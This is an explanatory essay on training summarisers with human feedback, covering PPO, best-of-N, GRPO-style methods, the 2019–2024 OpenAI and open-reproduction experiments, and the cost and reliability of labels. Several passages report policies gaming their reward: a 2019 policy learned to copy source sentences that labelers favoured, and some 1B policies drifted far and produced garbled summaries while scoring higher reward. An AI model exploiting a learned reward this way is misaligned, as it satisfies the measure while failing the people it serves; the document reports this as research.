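Using the raw reward makes the estimate noisy. If all the sampled summaries earn between 1 and 3, the update pushes up the probability of every one, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline of about 2 makes the update push down the probability of summaries that score below it. The average update stays the same, because probabilities add up to 1 and the effects of subtracting a constant cancel out. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected.

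PPO, the algorithm that both OpenAI teams used, adds a learned baseline and a limit on the size of each change. For the 6.7B model, a round of training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote summaries of 256 posts.
2. The reward model scored each finished summary, and the supervised model supplied the probabilities for the penalty. The log ratio of a summary is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the software can subtract the penalty token by token and add the score at the last one.
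3. A value network predicted, at each token, how much reward was still to come, and the software used these predictions to calculate an advantage for every token.
4. The policy and the value network were updated in four passes over the same batch, which the team then replaced with new summaries.

The predictions let PPO assign credit within a summary. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.5 after "My" and 0.8 after "My sister". Leaving out the penalty, the token "sister" has improved the outlook by 0.3. Had the policy written "brother", which the post contradicts, the prediction might have dropped to −0.6. In general, the surprise at each token is

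$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where *V* is the prediction, *s_t* is the post plus the tokens before position *t*, and *r_t* is any reward received at that token. The advantage adds up the current surprise and all later ones, with each further token reducing the weight by a factor λ:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If the summary continues "crashed my car" with no further surprises until the final score, which is 0.5 higher than predicted, the advantage of "sister" is 0.3 + 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.71. A λ of 1 would make the estimate noisy because each token would get full credit for everything that followed, while a λ of 0 would rely entirely on the value network's next prediction, which may be wrong.

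In the update, PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the summary. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

averaged over the tokens. Take a token that had a probability of 0.20, with ε set to the common value of 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the update stops pushing once the probability passes 0.24. If the advantage is negative, it stops below 0.16. But if changes elsewhere in the network have raised the probability of a bad token to 0.25, clipping doesn't apply and the update pushes it back down at full strength. In the first pass every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. It matters in the later passes, when the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the batch.

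Clipping restrains how much the policy changes in a single round, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the supervised model over the whole run, which took about 3,900 rounds for the 6.7B policy.

### Why the value network is separate

The value network learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow. Ziegler and colleagues had used one shared network for the policy and the value predictions, which saves memory. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates meant to improve the predictions could damage the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks achieved clearly higher reward.

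Keeping the networks separate also let them start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which can already distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The copy is an imperfect start because the reward model's output is meaningful only once the summary is complete, so the value network has to learn to forecast the final reward from an unfinished summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced the experiment with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found that their reward models' outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. They still recommend this starting point, citing earlier evidence that it improves the first updates to the policy.

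### Best-of-N

A reward model can improve summaries without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes *N* summaries of a post and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to produce summaries for labellers to compare, and to test the effect of optimising ROUGE instead of a reward model. The method suited that test because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference in scale between the two measures doesn't matter.

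Although best-of-N changes no weights, it changes the probability of each summary, so it has a KL divergence from the supervised model. Rank all possible summaries of a post by score, and let *u* be the share of the supervised model's output that scores lower than a given summary. For a single sample, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of *N* has a value near *u* only if one sample lands there and the other *N* − 1 fall below it, which makes that value *Nu*^(*N*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

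$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N - 1}{N}$$

provided that ties are rare. For *N* = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Eight samples give 1.2 nats and 512 give 5.2, so each further eightfold increase in sampling adds only about 2 nats. Reaching the 14 nats of the 6.7B PPO policy would take more than 3 million samples per post.

That comparison understates how well best-of-N performs. When a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy earned the same average score from the reward model, labelers rated their summaries about equally, even though the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. The optimal policy has the smallest KL divergence from the supervised model for the average score it achieves, so this result suggests that PPO did not reach the optimum and that some of its movement away from the supervised model did not raise its score. A nat of KL divergence therefore shouldn't be treated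 as the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

With best-of-*N* at *N* = 64, the supervised model has to write 64 summaries for every post and the reward model has to score them all, whereas a trained policy has to write only one. After 15,625 posts, the supervised model has written a million summaries, as many as the PPO policy wrote in its whole training run. Researchers can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model on its own best samples, which they call rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, typically with 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt.

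### What the computation costs

PPO uses four networks at once: the policy, the value network, the reward model and a frozen copy of the supervised model. In the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main runs, each had 6.7 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, their weights would take up about 107 gigabytes in total. Adam, the optimiser, stores two more numbers for every parameter of the policy and the value network, which would take roughly another 107 gigabytes, not counting gradients and intermediate results.

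Training the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days, or nearly 28 GPU-seconds to write, score and learn from each of the million summaries. The paper lists this compute and the cost of the labels among the method's limitations.

For their 6.9B model, Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs and moved the reward model and the frozen supervised model into ordinary memory to free GPU memory. Reinforcement learning runs have since become much larger. The last training stage of Olmo 3.1, an open model trained to solve problems with long chains of reasoning, took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, according to figures Lambert quotes. However, that stage rewarded answers that a program could check and didn't rely on human preferences.

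### What the open reproduction added

PPO has a reputation for failing because of details that papers leave out. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 such details while reproducing the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used one learning rate for all three training stages and repeated each run with four random seeds. Larger models again produced better summaries, so the recipe works outside OpenAI. The evidence for individual PPO details is weaker, because the team tested only one by training with and without it. They based their other recommendations on the original code, earlier work and their own reasoning.

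The reward model learns to give a valid score only at the end token, so an unfinished summary has no meaningful score. The reproduction gives unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, which also discourages the policy from writing up to the length limit. Programmers often also use the end token to pad short texts to a common length, then exclude all padding from the training loss. Huang and colleagues advise against this because the supervised model would never learn to stop.

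The choice of −1 is somewhat arbitrary. In one example from the paper, the reward model gave the human reference a score of about −1.7, so a policy would have received a higher reward for leaving that summary unfinished than for matching the reference. The rule works only if the policy can usually score above −1.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, often helps in other settings but is also likely to cause problems in PPO. The same token would get a different probability each time the software calculated it, so the ratios would no longer start at 1 and the KL penalty would become unreliable. The reproduction therefore turns dropout off in all three stages.

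The one detail the team tested was reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5, which served as judge, preferred them less often. At equal lengths there was little difference, so whitening seems to have affected the summaries' length more than their quality. The team also whitened the advantages, subtracting their mean as well as dividing by their standard deviation, but did not test the effect.

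It isn't entirely clear which posts OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues guessed that it reused the posts from supervised fine-tuning, which would mean going through them eight or nine times in a million episodes. But the appendix to the 2020 paper describes a larger pool. Reinforcement learning doesn't need reference summaries, so OpenAI could include posts whose references it had filtered out. That gave it 287,790 posts, of which it set aside about 5% for testing. Each remaining post would have come up fewer than four times on average.

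Despite the penalty, two of the 1B policies trained with β at 0.05 moved far from the supervised model (about 50 and 85 nats), and the judge rated their summaries very poorly.

### Simpler algorithms

Much of PPO's complexity comes from the value network, which uses as much memory as the policy and is hard to train well. Newer methods replace it with extra samples. They build on REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 that multiplies each update by the reward minus a simple baseline.

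In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the policy writes several summaries of the same post, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four summaries receive rewards of 1.3, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, the baseline for the first is 0.23 and its advantage is 1.07. Any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a post cancels out, whereas in PPO the value network has to learn to predict it.

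The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the whole group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also keeps PPO's clipping. In the example, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.53, so the first summary's advantage is 1.5. Because of the division, the advantages would be the same if the gaps between the four rewards were ten times smaller, so near-ties would affect the policy as strongly as clear wins. This matters when the rewards come from a fallible reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

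Both methods give every token in a summary the same advantage. If a summary is good except for one false word, the update raises or lowers the probability of all its words together, and the policy learns which word was wrong only by comparing many samples. For texts of 48 tokens, this may be an acceptable drawback of removing a network.

Lambert reports that GRPO is particularly popular for training models to reason, and that much recent work adapts it to very large models and long answers. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) calculates one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, because single-token ratios can be erratic. CISPO limits the weight of each token's update without cutting it to zero, so rare but important tokens still contribute. Developers often use different software to write answers and to train the policy, and other corrections deal with the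 slightly different probabilities the two can assign to the same token, even when the weights are identical.

As of 2026, the KL penalty is still the most common restraint in training on human preferences, but many developers turn it off when training models to reason. In those runs a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the kind of text a reward model was trained on.

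## Did the summaries get better?

A rising reward shows only that the policy has learned to produce summaries that the reward model scores higher, not that the summaries are better. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 therefore all used human judges as well. Their verdicts were favourable each time, but one was much weaker evidence of improvement than it first seemed.

### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

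*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had published in 2018. The ratings covered 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with five summaries, four by models and one by the site's editors. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale.

The team first tested how well ROUGE identified good summaries, defined as those that had a high average rating and were among the best two for their article. Only 39% of the summaries ROUGE-1 picked were good, and it picked only 43% of the good ones. A system trained to maximise ROUGE would therefore often be rewarded for summaries that readers did not rate highly.

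The replacement was a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained text encoder that the team left unchanged because they had so little data. They trained one version to reproduce the ratings and another, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. Five summaries make ten pairs, so the 500 articles supplied up to 5,000 comparisons. On held-out articles, the comparison version had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings without using a reference summary, against 0.49 for the other version and 0.29 for ROUGE-1. Its picks were good 56% of the time, a clear improvement on ROUGE that still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

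The team then trained two summarisers on the learned reward. The first built summaries from whole sentences of the article. Five readers rated its output for 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and it averaged 2.52. Two systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66, and the lower-rated one had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. The second summariser was a cleaner test, because the team changed only the reward of an existing system. On 20 articles, three readers gave the version trained on the learned reward an average of 2.20, against 1.75 for the version trained on ROUGE. They rated it higher on 75% of the articles and lower on 15%.

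Other parts of each system also shaped the summaries. In the first system, the team added a bonus for every sentence taken from the first three in the article, and set its size by looking at the results. In the second, the reward trained only the part that chose sentences, while the part that rewrote them had learned from reference summaries in the usual way. The rewriter also introduced mistakes. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, had turned up late, but the summary said Mayweather made the promise. The study is good evidence that a reward learned from ratings is a better target than ROUGE, but with 50 articles in total and a handful of readers, it is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

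### Sixty thousand labels and a policy that copied

Ziegler and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for two million episodes to write summaries of up to 75 tokens, in most runs without supervised fine-tuning first. Labelers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four summaries, and made 60,000 such choices for each dataset in the largest runs.

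The team collected most of these labels online, with labelers judging the policy's latest summaries as it trained. During training, the team also rebuilt the reward model 19 times, each time from all the labels collected so far. If labels ran short, training paused until more arrived. Labeling was scheduled to go faster at the start, so that halfway through a run labelers had provided three quarters of the labels due after training began.

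To compare two systems, the team had three labelers judge both systems' summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote decided the winner. The table shows how often the policy trained on 60,000 online labels won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with 60,000 labels of further training | 80% | 74% |
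| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Same method with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Same method with 60,000 labels collected offline | 64% | 65% |

A model of this size was very unlikely to be writing better summaries than people 96% of the time, and the result worried the team. The explanation is in the row for the first three sentences, where the policy lost to a program that only copies. The policy had also come to rely on copying. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles.

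The policy copied selectively. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". On news articles, the figure fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article started with a prefix such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues called their policies "smart copiers", but noted that the pretrained model also skipped such openings, so the human labels may have taught the policy little more than to copy.

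The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset, and 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. When they started from the supervised model instead and trained it on human choices, the resulting model copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences, and had the best ROUGE scores of their models. But only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Labelers preferred the copying model to this one, and a labeler who cared mostly about accuracy would have had good reason to.

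The instructions encouraged copying. Labelers had to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, and the instructions did not mention copying. Pretrained GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence, and those summaries tended to be accurate. Labelers chose them, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy produced more of them.

This account doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They chose the first three sentences of a post over the Reddit reference in 97% of comparisons. The suspicion that they were checking for copying as a shortcut fits the numbers better. A labeler can recognise a sentence from the post at a glance, but has to work out whether a paraphrase is true. Somebody who looks mainly for familiar sentences can answer quickly and will favour the opening of a post over almost anything written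 from scratch.

The evaluation could not reveal the problem, because labelers from the same company judged the trained policies under the same instructions as in training. Ziegler and colleagues called this arrangement "perilous". High win rates showed that the policy had learned what the labelers rewarded, but the researchers had to read the summaries themselves to see that this was not what they had wanted.

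### Why online collection hid the copying

Scale AI monitored its labelers by mixing in benchmark questions whose answers a few trusted labelers had already agreed on. The benchmark summaries all came from pretrained GPT-2, so at the start of a run labelers couldn't tell these questions from the real ones. As the policy changed, its summaries became recognisably different, and a good record on the benchmark became weaker evidence of how a labeler was judging four summaries made largely of copied sentences. The researchers' own later check also used only summaries from the pretrained model.

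Sending labels to the reward model soon after they arrived made things worse, because by the time the company identified a careless labeler, the policy might already have trained on that person's choices. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had finished. The system was also hard to debug because data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning were interleaved, so a fault in any one stopped all three.

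It is less clear than the paper's emphasis suggests whether online collection improved the summaries enough to justify this. Labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 71% of Reddit posts according to the introduction, but on 64% according to the table of results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On news articles the figure was 65%. The researchers also noted that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. But the online policy had had more opportunity to learn the labelers' habits, and the same pool of labelers made these comparisons.

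The results are also hard to interpret because runs vary randomly and human labels were too expensive for the team to repeat each one. The online policy's average ROUGE score on news was three points higher than the offline policy's, but the team acknowledges in a footnote that the gap could be largely noise. The table's Reddit results support that caution, since the policy with 60,000 labels did worse than the one with 30,000. In the team's other experiments, on continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough and online collection made no noticeable difference.

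Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data was the main limit on their results and that online collection had made the data worse. They planned to collect labels in batches instead. Labelers would judge a batch of summaries, the reward model would train on their judgments and then stay fixed while the policy trained, and the new policy would generate the next batch. That would leave time to examine each batch of labels before using it.

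### Larger models and better-supervised labelers

Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan and made several other changes. They used larger policies, started them from supervised models, hired and trained the labelers themselves, and asked them to choose between two summaries instead of four.

On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For the 6.7B policy, the figure was around 70%. These results are much lower than 96% and more believable.

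This time the policies had not learned to copy. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that appeared in the source in the same order. On Reddit posts, the share was 48.9% for the 6.7B supervised model and 46.0% for the 6.7B policy. For the smaller policy, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. Better labels probably helped, but starting from a supervised model may have mattered as much, since the 2019 policy that started from one copied few whole sentences even with the old labels.

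The summaries of the post about a first date at the beach illustrate the change. The supervised model had left out that this was the writer's first date ever. The 6.7B policy opened with that fact and added that the pair would be cycling there and that the writer was nervous and excited. It also included an unnecessary "Thanks!"

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, to show where the gains came from. The policies trained on human feedback beat the supervised models on all four, with the biggest gain in coverage. The 6.7B policy got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the 6.7B supervised model and 23% for the reference summaries. A summary that included any statement the post did not support, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy.

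### How much of the gain was length?

A longer summary can cover more of the post, so a large gain in coverage may have come mostly from the policy learning to write up to the length limit. Filtering the reference summaries by length reduced this effect, but the policies still wrote summaries near the upper limit.

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the rest with a logistic regression on the labelers' comparisons. In the notation of the earlier sections, it amounts to

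$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

where *s* is one number for each system and *c* measures how much labelers favour length. Once the regression has estimated these values, setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the preference that length does not explain.

Correcting for length lowered the 6.7B policy's win rate against the references by about five points, to roughly 65%. In log-odds, the rate fell from about 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for around a quarter of the policy's advantage over the references. It accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The policy also beat both the supervised model and the references when the team compared summaries of similar length.

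Whether to make the correction depends on what the summaries are for. Learning to use the space is an improvement if 48 tokens is the limit and readers want as much information as possible, but if they want brevity, some of the gain is an artefact of the test. Even after the correction, about two thirds of the gap with the supervised model remains.

### From Reddit to the news

To test whether its policies had merely adapted to the Reddit forums, the team had them summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

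| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rise in rating per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B policy trained on feedback about Reddit | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| 6.7B policy trained on feedback about Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B supervised model trained on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
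| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, a Google model, trained on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

Human feedback on Reddit summaries raised the 6.7B model's rating on news by 0.84 points, almost to the level of the same-sized model trained on news summaries. On news, it copied 51.2% of its two-word sequences from the source, compared with 56.9% for the Reddit-trained supervised model and 68.8% for T5. So the labelers had taught it something about summarising that was not specific to Reddit posts.

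OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company's announcement of the work, goes further and says that with length controlled, the 6.7B policy's news summaries were rated above the human references. The last column shows why this claim needs caution. If the policy's rating kept rising by 0.87 for every 100 characters, it would reach about 6.5 at the references' average length, higher than the rating of anything the labelers saw, including the article's first three sentences. But that adjustment adds 139 characters, and the policy's summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters around their average. Shortening the references to 175 characters instead, at their own rate of 0.14, gives them about 5.35, still slightly above the policy's 5.25. This second calculation stays close to real data because the references vary enough in length. Both calculations assume that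 ratings change linearly with length, so the safest reading is the one in the paper's abstract, that the summaries were nearly as good as the references, though the references were a low standard on this dataset.

### Optimising ROUGE instead

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the gains could have come from optimising any reasonable measure, with human preferences adding little. They applied best-of-*N* to the 1.3B supervised model, using ROUGE or one of three reward models to select from up to 2,048 summaries. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with the references.

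Summaries selected using ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those selected using the reward models, at a substantially lower win rate, and then got worse faster. This happened even though ROUGE had the unusual advantage of comparing each summary with the human-written summary of the same post, while the reward models had only the post. On Reddit posts, labelers also preferred the trained policies to the supervised models, even though the trained policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores, which is further evidence against ROUGE.

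The firmest result of the early work is that people preferred summaries optimised for a learned reward to those optimised for ROUGE. Two teams found this, using different models and different kinds of human judgment, though the test by Böhm and colleagues was the smaller of the two.

### The baseline nobody could afford

It is harder to say that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them. The supervised models in the 2020 experiments learned from TL;DRs that Reddit users had written without pay. The policies learned from the same TL;DRs and then from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised labeling. A fair test would have been to pay labelers to spend the same hours writing good summaries, then train a supervised model on them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say the baseline was too expensive.

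The 18-point gap between 61% and 43% combines the benefit of learning from comparisons with the benefit of learning from people who, unlike Reddit users, knew what the researchers meant by a good summary. A baseline trained on summaries written by the labelers would have helped separate the two effects, because it would have had the second benefit as well.

The news results suggest that a supervised model can write better summaries than the ones it imitates, so a model trained on summaries written by labelers might not be limited to their quality. Labelers rated T5 above the news references it was trained on, 5.92 to 5.54. A model that always writes the most probable next word can average away the occasional lapses of individual writers. However, a larger model was not an easy substitute for better data, since a supervised model with 13 billion parameters still did worse than its references.

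The team also argued that, for some future tasks, writing a good example will take rare skill or a lot of time, and judging one will be easier. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because a 48-token summary of a Reddit post is not such a task.

### What early readers made of it

Two of the first detailed responses appeared on the forum LessWrong in the week of the paper's release, in a discussion titled *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out a missing comparison there, asking how much of the gap would close if OpenAI had added its labelers' work to the Reddit data and used only supervised learning.

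Nostalgebraist also objected that the same labelers seemed to have trained and judged the policies. A model tuned to one person's taste will suit that person better than a model that wasn't. The same problem had arisen in 2019. The 2020 team had a partial answer. In the main evaluation, the labelers agreed with the researchers as often as they agreed with one another, 73% of the time, so they were not following a shortcut of their own. But this doesn't establish that other readers would share their preference.

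A third complaint was that the paper blurred two ideas, learning a reward from comparisons and optimising it with reinforcement learning, which made it unclear which one had improved the summaries. In the best-of-N experiments, labelers liked the best-of-N summaries about as much as PPO summaries with the same average reward. This suggests that the reward model was responsible for most of the quality and that PPO was mainly a way to get it from a single sample.

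The move away from online collection drew a milder response. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, thought batching was mostly a practical convenience, since researchers can analyse each batch as a whole. Yet in 2017 Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on simulated tasks, had concluded that human feedback needed to arrive throughout training, because a reward model fixed in advance could lead to bizarre behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues had also reported that their best summaries required online collection.

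The 2020 paper describes its approach as "offline", which makes the conflict look sharper than it was, because labelers did judge summaries from new policies between training runs. A count from the paper's breakdown of the labels gives about 14,700 comparisons, or 23% of the total, that included at least one summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Most of these came in the last round. More than half of all comparisons involved only references and two early supervised models. So a modest share of fresh labels was enough for good results, at least with a penalty that kept the policy from moving too far. Collecting labels in batches also let the team check whether the labelers' standards changed. Most batches included comparisons between supervised summaries and references, and the labelers' preference between the two stayed about the same throughout.

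None of this shows that batch collection produces better summaries than online collection under equal conditions. The 2020 project also had larger models, a supervised starting point and better-trained labelers, and the team never ran an online version for comparison. Shah concluded only that label quality matters a great deal. He also warned against reading too much into a win over the reference summaries, whose quality was uneven.

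### The open reproduction

Four years later, Huang and colleagues could test whether the result depended on OpenAI's models or its judges. They trained Pythia reward models on OpenAI's published comparisons, but used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, to choose between each policy's summaries and the references.

The best 6.9B policy beat the references nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8B and 6.9B policies outperformed the 1.3B policy that OpenAI released. The two 1B policies that drifted far from their supervised models won less than 20% of the time, although they earned higher rewards after the penalty than the other 1B runs. Some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

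Like the policies, the reward models improved with size. They matched the human choices in OpenAI's validation data 62.8% of the time at 1B, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. Their agreement with GPT-3.5 rose much more steeply, from about 40% to 73% and then 77%. The smallest reward model therefore agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, so the 1B policies were judged by a standard very different from the one they had trained on. For the same reason, the 80% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 70%, which came from a different judge.

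One post in the paper came from someone in a five-year relationship who had had unwanted feelings for a friend for three months. The 1B supervised model's summary mentioned the feelings but left out the girlfriend. The 1B PPO policy's summary covered more, including both the feelings and the girlfriend as well as the writer's despair, and the 6.9B reward model scored it at 2.9, against −3.4 for the supervised summary. But the score did not reflect a fault in the PPO summary, which followed its mention of the friend with "I love her deeply". A reader would probably take "her" to be the friend, when the post describes loving the girlfriend.

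The new policies also wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and their win rates rose with length. When the team compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference, the PPO policies still beat the supervised models at every length. GPT-3.5 had no part in OpenAI's labeling, so this result partly answers the objection that the original policies had learned only what their own judges preferred. However, a language model may share people's bias towards longer answers.

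## What do the rankings cost, and what does each one buy?

OpenAI's data collection in 2020 was expensive compared with earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues needed "thousands of labeler hours" for their training set of 64,832 comparisons, plus a good deal of their own time. They don't report the wage or the total cost, but their appendix describes the work in enough detail to follow one comparison from start to finish, and later papers give prices for similar judgments.

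### The making of a comparison

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the cases where people disagreed, and wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group from Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

New labelers started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the real work. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching the post's style. The researchers gave no rule for trading one quality against another and expected labelers to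 learn how from practice and feedback.

Trained labelers judged each comparison in two stages. They first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This step exposes summaries that make sense only to somebody who already knows the story, such as the TL;DR about a first date "after 3 years in a relationship". The labelers then read the post and marked their choice on the nine-point confidence scale.

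The team gave between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions to other labelers as well. It used the answers to find people who often disagreed with the rest, and showed them those cases so that they could improve. The researchers occasionally judged comparisons too, to check how well each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and some discussed their disagreements with a researcher by video call. The team kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

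Labelers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished. This presumably made them less tempted to take shortcuts, such as the quick check for copied sentences that may have spoiled the 2019 labels.

"Thousands" of hours covers a wide range. If the total was 3,000 hours, each comparison took 2.8 minutes on average and would have cost $0.69 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, or about $45,000 for the whole set. If the total was 9,000 hours, each comparison took 8.3 minutes on average and would have cost $2.08 at the same wage, or about $135,000 for the set. The real wage may have varied a good deal between labelers, since 45% of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey were American and 30% were Filipino.

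Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) report in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that OpenAI's public dataset contains 92,000 comparisons. About 27,000 of these were outside the training set. They were presumably used for validation and evaluation, and would have added about 40% to the labelling cost.

### How often labelers agreed

Even after this training and checking, two labelers who judged the same pair in the training data chose the same summary only 72% of the time. Labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, with a standard error of three points. That agreement was 77% on pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, for which the team had the most researcher labels.

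Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same reinforcement learning policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient ones compared a supervised model's summary with the reference. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% to 80% of the time, unless they had discussed the comparison. Closer supervision could therefore have helped labelers only to a limited extent, because the researchers who set the standard often disagreed about how to apply it.

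Agreement has been no higher in other projects. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors judged 50 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and agreed on 60%. With so few pairs, that figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The paper also cites 63% agreement for a widely used set of chatbot answer comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022.

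One remedy is to have more people judge each comparison. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, at three times the price.

A gain of five points sounds poor for that money, but it probably understates the improvement, because the researchers' own choices were unreliable too. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and every judge finds it with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 72% means

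$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.83. The majority of three such judges is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1 - q) \approx 0.92$$

A single researcher, who is also right 83% of the time, would then agree with that majority in about 78% of cases. The team measured 77%. In this model, voting more than halves the error rate, from 17% to 8%, but most of that gain doesn't show up in a comparison with one fallible researcher. The close match suggests that many disagreements were independent mistakes. It doesn't show that every pair has a right answer, and the model doesn't account for some pairs being harder than others.

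The team nevertheless collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover as many pairs as possible. A calculation of how much information each label gives the reward model supports that choice.

### Less than a fifth of a bit

Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. A labeler's choice between two summaries also has two possible outcomes, but it gives much less than one bit about which summary is better because the choice is often wrong.

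Take the researchers' choice as the right answer, and assume that before the label arrives either summary is equally likely to be the better one. Assume also that the label is right 73% of the time on every pair, and ignore the labeler's confidence. The information in the label is then

$$I = 1 + 0.73 \log_2 0.73 + 0.27 \log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

The two logarithmic terms represent the uncertainty that remains after the label. They would be zero at 100% accuracy, so the label would provide a full bit, and at 50% they would cancel the 1, so it would provide no information.

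All 64,832 labels together would carry about 10,300 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, which is less than the text of one long Reddit post. A network with billions of parameters can't learn to read or judge prose from so little data. The reward model already has those abilities from its earlier training, and the labels mostly teach it which of the things it can detect matter to the labelers.

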